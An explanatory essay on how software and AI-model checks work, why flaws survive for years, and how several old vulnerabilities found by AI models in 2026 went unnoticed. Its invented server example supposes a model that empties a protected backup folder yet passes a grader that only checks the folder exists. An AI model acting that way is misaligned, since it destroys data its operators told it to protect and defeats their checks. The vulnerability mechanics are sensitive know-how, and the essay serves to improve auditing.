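# Why Flaws Survive for Years in Reviewed Code, and What This Means for Auditing AI Models

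## How are code and AI models checked, and what can a passed check show?

Software that experts have read, tested and attacked for years can still contain flaws that are decades old. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. A flaw here means an error in code, in a test or in an argument that makes it do or conclude something wrong under some conditions. A software flaw that an attacker could use is a vulnerability. Programmers and security specialists have half a dozen established ways to look for flaws, and the companies that build AI models check them by methods with much the same structure. People rely on these checks when they release programs and models, so it matters exactly what a passed check shows.

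### Checking software

The function isLeapYear, used in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), can serve as an example for all the methods. It should return true when a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. Suppose a programmer forgets the exception for centuries and writes a version that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. It gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, but the wrong one for 1900 and 2100.

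A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Bell's lecture notes *Testing* (2023) give the usual scope as a single method, class or object; integration tests cover combinations of these units, and system tests cover the whole program. Mughal and Bilal count four parts in every test: the input, the program, the output, and the test oracle, which is whatever is used to decide whether the output is right. The oracle is the difficult part. It is easy to look up whether 1900 was a leap year, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers therefore often settle for a partial oracle. DevelopSense, a website on software testing, gives the example of a program that computes cosines, where a tester who doesn't know the cosine of 72 can still see that 4.2 is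 wrong. A unit test examines behaviour on the inputs its author picked, and it relies on the expected values being right and the testing software working.

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change or existing code and judges it against their own idea of what the code should do. A reviewer who also believes that every fourth year is a leap year will therefore approve the faulty function. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats people as the final source of such judgements where no automated oracle will do, since they may know informal expectations and norms. But people don't all know the same ones, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. Reviewers also generally trust that the functions a piece of code calls do what their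 names suggest.

Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures. Carlini and colleagues report that FFmpeg, a library that most large video services use, has been fuzzed with millions of random video files. The oracle is normally a crash, or an alarm from a tool that detects illegal uses of memory. Barr and colleagues class this as an implicit oracle, because a crash is wrong in almost any program and nobody has to write down the correct output. Fuzzing therefore finds a flaw only if the generated inputs reach it and it causes a crash or an alarm. A fuzzer could run isLeapYear on every year in history and report nothing, because a wrong answer does not crash the program.

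Static analysis programs read code without running it and look for known error patterns, such as using memory that has already been released. They rely on a list of patterns, and nobody's list includes forgetting the century rule. They also tend to raise many false alarms. InfoQ (2026) reported a complaint by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek that static analysers produce large numbers of hypothetical flaws that people must then sort at great expense, while fuzzers produce crashes without context that can stay unresolved for months. In both cases, a person has to act as a second oracle and judge what the automatic one has flagged.

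In a security audit, specialists (often from an outside firm) spend a fixed period searching a system for vulnerabilities by reading the code, running tools and trying to break in. The contract sets the scope, and the auditors assume that everything outside it is sound. That may include the libraries the program depends on and the hardware it runs on. They also look only for flaws an attacker could exploit, so they might notice the missing century rule and leave it out of their report.

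Formal verification, the most thorough check, proves mathematically that a program satisfies a written specification for all inputs, whereas a test covers only some. The proof takes as given the specification, the software that checks the proof, and a mathematical model of how the programming language behaves. If the specification defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4, the faulty isLeapYear passes with a valid proof. *Testing Against Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1991), which develops a logical theory of testing, stresses that proofs rest on hypotheses too. For example, a proof may hold only for the inputs its writer had in mind. The paper remarks in passing, without giving data, that more than half of the factorial programs that people had proved correct accept negative numbers and then loop on them.

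Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do some of this checking. In the procedure of Carlini and colleagues, a model reads the code, guesses where a vulnerability might be, runs the program to confirm or reject the guess, and writes a report, which a second copy of the model then screens. Google's firmware team uses a pipeline that cross-checks candidate flaws and tests whether an attacker could reach them before an engineer sees them. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) credits that pipeline with one of two independent discoveries of an old flaw in the code that starts up most servers. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a tool named AddressSanitizer confirms them so reliably. The available oracle therefore influenced which flaws they looked for.

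### Checking AI models

Developers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line, and reviewers cannot yet get close to a full account of that behaviour by reading the model's billions of numerical parameters. Developers therefore check a model mostly by running it and observing what it does. An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes the parts of an evaluation. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and developers run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. The harness is the software that runs the evaluation and lets the model act, including the tools and isolated environment given to the model. Anthropic has separate names for the software that does each job, but "harness" covers both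 here. The grader is the program, model or person that scores the output, and so serves as the evaluation's test oracle.

In an invented example, a company wants to let a model look after its servers but worries that it might delete backups. In the test task, the disk is nearly full, and the company tells the model to free 20 gigabytes and leave the folder named "backups" alone. For every trial, the harness starts a fresh simulated server and gives the model a command line. When the model reports that it has finished, the grader, a short script, checks that 20 gigabytes are free and that a folder named "backups" exists. The company writes 50 variants of the task, with different files and wording, and runs each ten times, and all 500 trials pass.

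The company could have chosen another kind of grader. Anthropic's guide describes code graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can wrongly reject a valid solution that their author did not foresee. A second model can grade open-ended answers, but people have to calibrate it against their own judgement. Human experts give the best grades but are slow and expensive. The guide also separates the transcript, which records everything the model wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the model finished. A model may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The script in the example checks the outcome, which is the sounder choice.

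Models also undergo external audits, in which an organisation other than the developer runs its own evaluations, using its own tasks and graders, or reviews the developer's evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit research group, both do this kind of work. Auditors generally have to assume that the version they receive is the one the public will get, and they can examine only what the developer gives them access to.

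A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as the results of these checks, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. The company with the servers might claim that the model is safe enough to run unattended at night. It could support this with two further claims. The first is that the model leaves protected files alone, with the 500 trials as evidence. The second is that staff can restore any files it does delete within a day from copies held elsewhere, with a restoration drill as evidence. The argument also depends on the model behaving on the real servers as it did on the simulated ones, which no trial establishes. Any flaw in the evaluation becomes a flaw in the safety case.

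### The logical form of a pass

Each pass described so far means that the check found no failure on certain inputs, as judged by a certain oracle, assuming that certain parts work. In a code review, the inputs are the lines the reviewer read, and the oracle is the reviewer's judgement. A proof covers all inputs, and its oracle is a specification together with a proof checker. Like a test result, it still depends on its oracle and on the assumption that certain parts work.

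Bernot gave this a formal shape. He argued that a set of tests means nothing by itself and defined a testing context as a triple (H, T, O), in which T is the set of tests, O is the oracle, and H is a set of hypotheses about the program that fill the gap between passing the tests and being correct. A good context satisfies

H + success of T via O ⇔ correctness.

Read from left to right, this means that a program which satisfies the hypotheses and passes the tests is correct. For isLeapYear, one hypothesis might be that if the function is right about one century year it is right about all of the same kind. Strong hypotheses allow few tests. At one extreme the hypothesis is simply "the program is correct" and the set of tests is empty, which Bernot called the lazy example; at the other the tester tries every possible input, which is rarely feasible. He also rearranged the formula:

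incorrectness + success ⇒ not H.

If a program passes its tests but later turns out to be wrong, and the oracle judged the test results correctly, then at least one hypothesis behind the tests was false. Bernot observed that people usually leave these hypotheses implicit.

The oracle itself may be faulty. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, call an oracle complete for a test if it passes every correct result, and sound if every result it passes is correct. An oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, where that precision would do, is incomplete and causes false alarms, which somebody will notice. An unsound oracle lets wrong results pass without any alarm. A passed test therefore shows that the program is correct on that test only if the oracle is sound. Staats and colleagues write that in practice oracles rarely are, for instance because they observe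 only part of what the program does. The company's grader has this defect. It checks only that a folder named "backups" exists, so a model that deletes every file inside but leaves the empty folder will pass.

The last clause of the form, about the parts, can also be false without anyone noticing. If the command line in the simulated server lacks permission to delete anything in that folder, every model will pass the task, however reckless. Nor can anyone list every assumption this clause covers. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, and that a physicist can never be sure of having thought of them all. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) sets out the argument. Checkers therefore have reason to examine the assumptions that would do the most damage if false.

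The form begins with "no failure" because prohibitions are the only requirements that tests can refute without further assumptions about the system, as *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) proves. For example, a single deletion refutes the prohibition "The model never deletes backups", but no number of trials without a deletion can establish it.

### Running a check again

The faulty isLeapYear passes a unit test with the inputs 2019, 2023, 2024 and 2028. If the programmer runs the same test every night for ten years, the function passes about 3,650 times. None of those runs shows whether it handles 1900 correctly, because the test doesn't include that year.

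*Miscomputation in software* (2017) uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to explain why passing a new test makes a program more likely to be correct, while passing an exact repetition of an old test does not. As a made-up example, suppose a program is correct with probability 0.9, a correct program always passes, and a flawed one passes a given test with probability 0.5. After one pass, the probability that the program is correct is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.947. A pass on a second, independent test raises it to about 0.973. But if the second test repeats the first, and the program always does the same thing with the same input, a flawed program that passed once is certain to pass again, so the probability stays at 0.947.

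AI models do not always do the same thing with the same input, so repeating a test can reveal failures that a few trials would not. Suppose that the company's model deletes the whole backup folder in 1 trial out of 100. The chance of never seeing this is about 95 per cent with five trials, but only about 5 per cent with 300. However, more trials only give a better estimate of how often this grader reports a failure on these tasks. If the model empties the folder without deleting it, the grader will wrongly pass the trial because the folder still exists, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

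Re-running a check means repeating it with its assumptions unchanged. This is sensible after somebody has altered the program or the model, and most automated testing exists for that purpose. But according to Mughal and Bilal, an oracle that takes its expected results from what the code already does catches later changes, not flaws that are already present. Re-questioning a check means examining whether its assumptions, oracle and scope still hold. The programmer would ask which kinds of year the test leaves out and where the expected answers came from. The company would read its grading script and compare "the folder exists" with what it wanted to know, without running more trials of the model.

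Three things might explain why some flaws survive many passed checks. People may follow a positive test strategy, testing a belief mainly on cases where it predicts success. For example, someone who believes that every fourth year is a leap year may try 2024 and never think of 1900, which was not a leap year. Some flaws may also be in trusted components, the parts that a check assumes are correct and does not examine, so repeated checks miss them. Finally, reviewers may become habituated, responding less to something they meet repeatedly without consequence, and so read the hundredth clean result less carefully than the first.

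## How long do flaws survive, and does a long life prove a blind spot?

These three explanations are unnecessary if flaws would last just as long by chance. To judge that, we need to know how long flaws usually last. Several researchers have measured this on a large scale, counting a flaw's lifetime from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it.

### Measured lifetimes

Version control systems record the date of every change to a program, called a commit, so researchers can usually date a fix. The commit that introduced the flaw is harder to identify. Developers may have moved or rewritten the faulty line since, and if the flaw is a missing check, there is no faulty line to trace. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated how long flaws survive on average instead of dating each one exactly. They linked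 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to the commits that fixed them in eleven open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, the browser Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. For each fix, they looked up which earlier commits had last changed the lines it removed and the lines around those it added. This often gave several candidates, so they averaged the candidates' dates, giving more weight to commits that came up more often.

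Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin developers or other researchers had already traced by hand. The true mean lifetime was 1,248 days, and the method overestimated it by 117 days. An older method, which takes the most recent candidate as the origin, underestimated it by 347 days. Single estimates were often wrong by years (the errors had a standard deviation of 933 days), so they report only averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities.

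The 5,436 vulnerabilities that could be dated had a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, or about 4 years, and a median of about 3. The mean was about 2 years in Chromium, the code base behind the Chrome browser, about 7 in OpenSSL, and almost 9 in tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the number of surviving flaws falls by the same proportion every year. The fit was excellent up to about 4,200 days and good up to about 5,000 (nearly 14 years), which covers 98% of the data.

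Modern fuzzers became widely used on open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to find many very old flaws at first, which would raise the average lifetime, and then to catch new flaws early, which would lower it. They compared memory errors in the Linux kernel, the natural target of fuzzing, with the kernel's other vulnerabilities up to 2020. They found neither this rise and fall nor a significant difference between the two groups. Yet one fuzzer, syzkaller, had led to more than 3,000 fixes in the kernel. Most of those flaws never entered the vulnerability catalogue, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release. A fuzzer that catches flaws within weeks keeps short lifetimes out of the data, so the measured average may not fall.

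In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox for nine years. Of 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities, half lasted more than 477 days, a quarter more than 3.2 years and a tenth more than 7.3 years. Their median for Firefox was 308 days, while Alexopoulos and colleagues found 1,082. The way flaws were dated probably explains much of this gap. Shi and colleagues counted from the first public release that contained the flaw. When several commits might have introduced it, their main estimate used the most recent. They also treated any flaw older than Firefox 4.0 as dating from that release in 2011, so no Firefox flaw in their data could be much more than nine years old.

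Flaw lifetimes vary just as widely in other projects. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, traces every confirmed vulnerability by hand to the commit that caused it. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) reports a median lifetime of just over seven years for 161 vulnerabilities, and *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) gives a mean of about eight. For collections of ready-made packages such as NPM, *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports average lifetimes between 847 and 1,473 days (about 2.3 to 4 years). Qu's *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (2026) covers about 125,000 flaws of every kind in the Linux kernel, not only vulnerabilities. Their mean lifetime was 2.1 years and their median was 0.7, and about 4% lasted more than ten years.

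### How old flaws would get by chance

Suppose that every flaw in a project has the same constant rate of discovery λ, whatever its age or kind. This is the null hypothesis: nothing in particular hides the old flaws. The share of flaws that survive for t years is then

S(t) = exp(−λt),

and the mean lifetime is 1/λ. With a mean of 4 years, the share that survives 18 years is exp(−18/4), or about 1%. With OpenSSL's mean of 7 years it is exp(−18/7), or about 8%. Out of 1,000 flaws, between 11 and 76 would reach that age without any blind spot. (Eighteen years lies beyond the range where the exponential fitted well, so these are the model's figures and not observed ones.) A flaw that has lasted 18 years is also no harder to find, under this hypothesis, than one from last week. It can expect to last another 4 or 7 years, just as it could on its first day.

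Anyone who reports the oldest flaw in a project has picked the most extreme case out of many. Among n flaws with the same discovery rate, the expected lifetime of the longest-lived one is the mean multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For curl's 161 vulnerabilities and a mean of eight years, this comes to about 45 years, which is longer than curl has existed. As of 2024, curl's longest-lived flaw had lasted almost 25 years, which needs no special explanation, so a flaw's age alone does not prove a blind spot.

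Alexopoulos and colleagues think their results fit this picture. When they pooled all eleven projects, some types of flaw lasted longer than others, as earlier researchers had found. But within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, the differences between types were not significant. The types that last long overall seem to be those common in projects where flaws of every type last long. They conclude that the order in which people discover a project's vulnerabilities looks random.

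That conclusion is probably too strong. They sorted the flaws into six broad categories, which could hide differences within a category, and errors of two or three years in single estimates would make moderate differences between categories hard to detect. Qu, with a much larger sample, found that race conditions in the kernel, which are errors that appear only when operations overlap in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average. Attempts to use an address that points to nothing, which tend to crash the program at once, lasted 2.2 years.

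### When some flaws are harder to find

Now let 90% of flaws have a discovery rate of 0.5 a year and the other 10% a rate of 0.02, and call them easy and hard. After t years, the hard share of the survivors is

0.1 exp(−0.02t) / [0.9 exp(−0.5t) + 0.1 exp(−0.02t)].

After ten years, the remaining easy flaws make up 0.6% of the original total and the remaining hard flaws 8.2%, so about 93% of all those left are hard.

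| Age in years | Flaws still undiscovered | Hard share of these | Hard share of flaws found at this age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 43% | 22% | 1% |
| 5 | 16% | 55% | 5% |
| 10 | 9% | 93% | 35% |
| 20 | 7% | 99.9% | 98% |

The last column helps in interpreting a particular old flaw. Most flaws still hidden after ten years are hard, but only 35% of those found at that age are, because people find the few remaining easy ones at 25 times the rate. With these numbers, a flaw found after ten years is still more likely to be an easy one that everybody happened to miss. A flaw found after twenty years is more likely to be hard.

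In this model, the average discovery rate of the remaining flaws drops from 0.45 a year at the start to 0.05 after ten years because people remove the easy ones first. No individual flaw gets harder to find, and no checker gets worse. Boris Beizer called this kind of result the pesticide paradox in his 1990 textbook *Software Testing Techniques*. *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out* (textarcana, 2011) reproduces a passage in which Beizer states as a law that any method of preventing or finding bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs" that the method cannot deal with.

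Many testers instead use the name "pesticide paradox" to mean that a fixed set of tests finds fewer new flaws the more often people repeat it. *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* (2011) separates the two meanings and points out that Beizer was warning against relying on a single method. When a programmer's tests stop finding flaws, writing more of the same kind would help if the old ones merely covered too few inputs, but not against Beizer's residue, the flaws that the method itself misses. For a fuzzer, that residue includes the missing century rule in isLeapYear, which has a discovery rate of zero.

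There is some evidence that real flaws do differ in how hard they are to find. If all flaws had the same constant discovery rate, their lifetimes would follow an exponential distribution, and the 90th percentile would be 3.3 times the median. The ratio is almost exactly that in the data from Alexopoulos and colleagues, but in the data from Shi and colleagues it is 5.6 for OpenBSD and 5.0 for Firefox. An exponential distribution with Qu's mean of 2.1 years would leave fewer than 1% of flaws alive after ten years, but about 4% survived that long. The Shi and Qu datasets both have more very short and very long lifetimes than a single discovery rate would produce, as a mixture of easy and hard flaws would. Some of the short lifetimes in the Shi data may come from the method used to date the flaws.

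*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) measures how often earlier fixes in the Linux kernel themselves needed fixing. AI models did most of the analysis. In 2025, fixes less than a month old attracted further fixes at a rate of 275 per 1,000 fixes per year. The rate was 23 for fixes between six months and a year old, 4.8 at three to five years, and 2.0 beyond five years. A single discovery rate cannot produce both the steep early fall and the slow later one. Beale notes that the rate is roughly proportional to one divided by age, a pattern that would arise if the discovery rates of different flaws ranged evenly over several orders of magnitude. But it could also arise if people mostly look at new code, and developers keep deleting and rewriting old code, which removes some of its flaws.

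### What the lifetimes leave out

All these studies count only flaws that somebody has found. The true mean lifetime must be longer, because it includes flaws that are still there, and the error can be large. Suppose each flaw has a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, so that the true mean is ten years, and suppose the number of new flaws that programmers introduce grows at a rate of 0.15 a year as the project expands. Among the flaws that people find in any one year, the number of age x is then proportional to

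exp(−0.1x) × exp(−0.15x) = exp(−0.25x).

In a growing project, the number of flaws found at age x depends on the share that survive to that age and on how many flaws programmers were introducing x years ago, when they introduced fewer. The observed ages follow an exponential distribution exactly, but with a mean of four years instead of ten, so a good exponential fit doesn't show that the measured mean is right. If the project later stops growing, the average age of newly found flaws will rise towards ten years, even though nobody has become worse at finding them.

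A flaw can't be older than the code that contains it, so lifetimes also depend on the age of the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. In the four projects where they compared the two, average lifetime closely tracked the average age of the code. Firefox, where the code was not getting older, showed no increase. If flaws last an average of seven years in one project and two in another, the difference may therefore be due more to when people wrote the code than to how well they checked it.

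Statistical methods can correct for some missing data but not for undiscovered flaws. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, applied survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities. If developers had not yet fixed a vulnerability in some version of the kernel, the analysis counted it as having survived at least until the end of the study. This accounts for known flaws that are waiting for a fix, but a flaw that nobody knows about isn't in the dataset. Przymus and colleagues also warn that their dates for when flaws were introduced are approximate, partly because the kernel's current version history starts only in 2005. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded vulnerabilities that led back to the first commit in that history from their hand-traced set, so the set is missing some of the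 oldest ones.

Changes in record-keeping can also create misleading trends. Kernel developers often add a label to a fix that names the commit it repairs, and both Qu and Beale rely on this label. Qu reports that developers found none of the flaws from 2010 within a year, but 69% of those from 2022, and calls this real progress. However, according to Beale, only 4% of commits carried the label in 2015, compared with 15 to 18% from 2019 to 2025. If a flaw from 2010 was fixed within six months, the fix probably has no label and is missing from Qu's data, while a flaw from 2010 that lasted until 2020 has a good chance of being included. LWN, a Linux news site, likewise warns that more consistent labelling can look like an increase in fixes. In Beale's data, the rate at which fixes of a given age needed fixing again barely changed between 2019 and 2025.

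### Hard to see, or nobody looked?

A flaw's yearly discovery rate is the number of hours of competent checking the code gets each year, multiplied by the chance that one such hour reveals the flaw. Its lifetime reflects only this product, not the two factors separately. Suppose experts read one piece of code for 100 hours a year, with a 1 in 5,000 chance per hour of finding a flaw, and somebody reads another for one hour a year, with a 1 in 50 chance. Both flaws have a discovery rate of 0.02 a year and an expected lifetime of 50 years, but the long lifetime suggests a blind spot only in the first case.

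A flaw may survive for years because few people look for it. Qu found that flaws lasted an average of 4.2 years in the kernel's drivers for the CAN bus, a network used mainly in vehicles, and 1.4 years in its graphics code. Qu guesses that few people test the CAN drivers, while graphics code gets dedicated fuzzing. Shi and colleagues, who compared Firefox with OpenBSD, similarly note that Firefox has more users, so more people probably search it for flaws.

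A project would need records of effort to tell whether a flaw survived because it is hard to see or because nobody looked properly. The records would have to show who read which files, for how long and in search of what, and which parts of the program its fuzzers reached. Researchers could then calculate discoveries per hour instead of per year. A fuzzer can run a faulty line a million times without creating the conditions under which it fails, so knowing that it reached the line is not enough. Alternatively, researchers could hold the effort fixed by giving the old version of a program to reviewers who don't know about its flaw and counting how many find it in, say, ten hours. If most do, earlier reviewers had probably never looked there properly. If hardly any do, the flaw is hard to see, at least for reviewers working that way.

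The kernel's code for USB devices comes close to such an experiment. A fuzzing project reported a batch of vulnerabilities there in 2017 and another in 2019, after a break. A different tool, which imitates USB devices, then found more in kernel versions that people had already fuzzed extensively. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues traced by hand were USB flaws that syzkaller had found. Since this code had received plenty of attention, the later finds suggest that the earlier techniques could not reach some of its flaws. By contrast, running one test script in a loop for about 20 minutes exposed a 19-year-old memory leak in the kernel's networking code. Qu writes that nobody had done this before.

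A much larger natural experiment began in 2026, when AI tools for finding flaws came into wide use. Beale estimates that by the third quarter, kernel developers were fixing code more than six months old at about three times the historical rate, after adjusting for better labelling. The median age of the vulnerabilities they fixed rose from a little over three years to 4.9 years. The rate of fixes rose about 2.5- to 3-fold for code one to four years old and 4- to 6-fold for code five to ten years old, though these two figures are not adjusted for labelling. If all flaws were equally hard to find and people had searched more everywhere, the rate should have risen by the same factor at every age. Beale suggests that the new methods help most with the flaws the old ones were worst at finding.

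Fixes to code more than six months old rose 4.5-fold in the core areas of the kernel and 3.4-fold in drivers. If the flaws had survived through neglect, drivers should have gained most, because people review and fuzz them less than the core. This is some evidence that the flaws were hard to see, but attention to the kernel also grew. First-time contributors wrote 258 fixes to code this old in the last quarter of 2025 and 3,149 in the third quarter of 2026, and Beale notes that researchers may have chosen to search the core areas. Without a count of the hours that people and machines spent on each area, nobody can say how much of the surge came from better methods and how much from more searching.

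## What hid the oldest bugs found recently?

A flaw's age alone doesn't show whether it was hard to see or whether hardly anyone had looked. The faulty lines of code are more informative because they show what a reviewer would have had to notice. Enough information is public to examine four flaws this way, all found by AI models in 2026. They were between 16 and 27 years old and were in the firmware of most of the world's servers, in OpenBSD, in the video library FFmpeg and in the Linux kernel. Developers have since fixed all four.

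### Oversized error messages in EDK II

Firmware is the first software to run when a computer switches on, before the operating system. Most hardware makers build theirs from EDK II, an open-source code base that the TianoCore project maintains. According to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which reprints a report from Ars Technica, virtually all firmware suppliers use this code extensively. Even Project Mu, Microsoft's hardened version, contained the flawed component.

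That component is a driver that lets a machine load its operating system over the network, as data centres do when they set up many servers at once. During loading, another device on the network may send an error message, for example because it cannot deliver a packet. The driver copies this message into a 504-byte field. The message can arrive in several pieces, so a loop copies them one by one and keeps a running total of their length. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) describes two errors in this loop.

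Once the total passes 504 bytes, the loop should copy only what still fits, but it copies the excess instead. If a 600-byte message arrives in one piece, the loop stores 96 bytes when it should store 504. The stored message is wrong, but nothing overflows. The copy runs into neighbouring memory only when the excess is larger than the field. The loop also writes at the wrong position, because after each piece it moves forward by the running total instead of the length of that piece. With 100-byte pieces, the first two land correctly at positions 0 and 100, but the third lands at 300 instead of 200.

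The loop therefore works correctly on short messages in one or two pieces. The arithmetic also implies that a tester who tried the obvious test, a single piece slightly over the limit, would have seen no crash. The tester could have found the error only by comparing the stored message with the original, which a fuzzer that watches for crashes does not do.

Google and Anthropic trace the faulty loop to April 2008. In November 2010 programmers carried it over into the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Early news reports counted from that date and called the flaw 16 years old. According to Faisal's summary of Anthropic's account, maintainers revised the code four times, security auditors reviewed it and fuzzing projects targeted it. In January 2024 the French security firm Quarkslab published nine other flaws in the same package, under the name PixieFail.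 More fuzzing followed, but it also missed this flaw, Kershaw (2026) notes in *This Week In Security*, citing Ars Technica.

Anthropic says that human reviewers tend to overlook abnormally large error messages, a case its model considered when it examined the loop. Error messages are usually short. Under the original internet standard for them, from 1981, a message repeats only the header and first eight bytes of the packet that caused the error, which comes to a few dozen bytes. The IPv6 standard, however, allows error messages of up to 1,280 bytes. The programmers who reused the loop in 2010 therefore carried over an assumption about size that the IPv6 standard contradicts, although the packets a machine sends while booting, and the errors they provoke, are mostly short.

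The Hacker News reports that the package has also had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and that in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it first among its unmaintained packages in need of one. This can account for only the last three of the 18 years the flaw survived, because somebody was responsible for the code during the first fifteen.

Two companies then found it separately in the same year. Google's firmware team found it in May with its pipeline of Gemini models. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes how an unreleased research model found it again in early September. That model worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. The dates in The Hacker News put the two finds about four months apart, though Faisal writes that they came within weeks of each other.

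Even four months is a short gap. If the flaw had a constant discovery rate of one find in 18 years, the chance of a second find within four months of the first would be about 2%. The rate had almost certainly risen, because tools had improved, more people were searching firmware, or both. Given the overlap, Anthropic warned that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too. An attacker who discovered it earlier, say in 2015, would have had good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of earlier reports doesn't show that nobody had found it.

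### Selective acknowledgements in OpenBSD

The flaw in OpenBSD is much harder to see in the code. It concerns TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data completely and in order. The sender numbers the bytes, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. In the original protocol, a receiver that had packets 1, 2 and 4 to 10 could acknowledge only the first two, so the sender would resend packets 3 to 10. Selective acknowledgement (SACK), an extension proposed in 1996, lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges. OpenBSD added it in 1998.

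Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenBSD keeps a list of "holes", the ranges of bytes that it has sent and the other side has not yet acknowledged. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, from 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the code goes through the list and shrinks or deletes the holes that the acknowledgement covers. If the acknowledgement reveals a new gap further on, the code adds a hole at the end of the list.

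Before any of this, the code checks that the end of the acknowledged range lies within the data currently in transit, but it doesn't check the start. The omission looks harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The code has another error further on. If one acknowledgement both deletes the only hole in the list and causes the code to add a new one, the code tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. In the example, the acknowledgement would have to start at or before byte 11 to delete the hole, and after byte 20 to reveal a new gap. No ordinary number satisfies both conditions, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the program never reaches this error.

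TCP sequence numbers have 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion they start again from zero, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD in effect goes the shorter way round. On a clock face, 2 comes before 5 by this rule. But 9 comes both after 5, because it is four hours from 5 to 9, and before 2, because it is five hours from 9 to 2. The rule works as long as all the numbers lie close together, as they do in every genuine acknowledgement, but the missing check on the start of the range lets a distant number in.

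A reviewer who judged each part separately could have approved all of them for good reasons. The missing check does no harm if the comparisons are reliable. The comparisons are reliable if the numbers are close together, which the missing check would have ensured. The crash is impossible if the rest is correct. Each judgment depends on another, so a reviewer has to consider all three together to notice that the reasoning is circular.

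A fuzzer would have detected the failure, because it is a crash, but random inputs rarely trigger it. If the hole starts 64,000 bytes before the highest acknowledged byte, a random starting number satisfies both comparisons about once in 67,000 tries. The fuzzer would also need a working connection, exactly one hole in the list, and an end of the range that passes the first check. A fuzzer built for this part of the protocol might well trigger the crash, but one that sends arbitrary packets almost certainly would not.

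### Slice numbers in FFmpeg

In both cases the error was there from the beginning, but in FFmpeg a harmless choice became a vulnerability seven years later, when somebody reorganised the code around it.

The choice was in the decoder for H.264, a widely used format for compressed video. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, called macroblocks, and groups these into one or more slices. To smooth the edges between blocks, the decoder sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring block, but only if that block is in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every block. Each entry is a 16-bit number from 0 to 65,535. The decoder first fills the whole table with 65,535 to mark that no block has been assigned to a slice yet.

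This is like a paper form on which an age of 99 means "unknown", which works until somebody aged 99 fills it in. The decoder counts slices with a larger 32-bit number and doesn't limit the count, so a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, contains a slice whose number equals the marker. A block in that slice at the edge of the frame then appears to have a neighbour in the same slice, although nothing is there. The decoder writes outside the memory reserved for the frame and crashes. Carlini and colleagues do not consider this a critical vulnerability, because it affects only a few bytes and would be hard to turn into a working attack.

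Real videos use a handful of slices per frame. A full high-definition frame has only 8,160 macroblocks, so even a video with a separate slice for each one would stay far below 65,535. The assumption that no slice ever reaches that number holds for practically every video anyone has made, but someone can deliberately construct a file that violates it.

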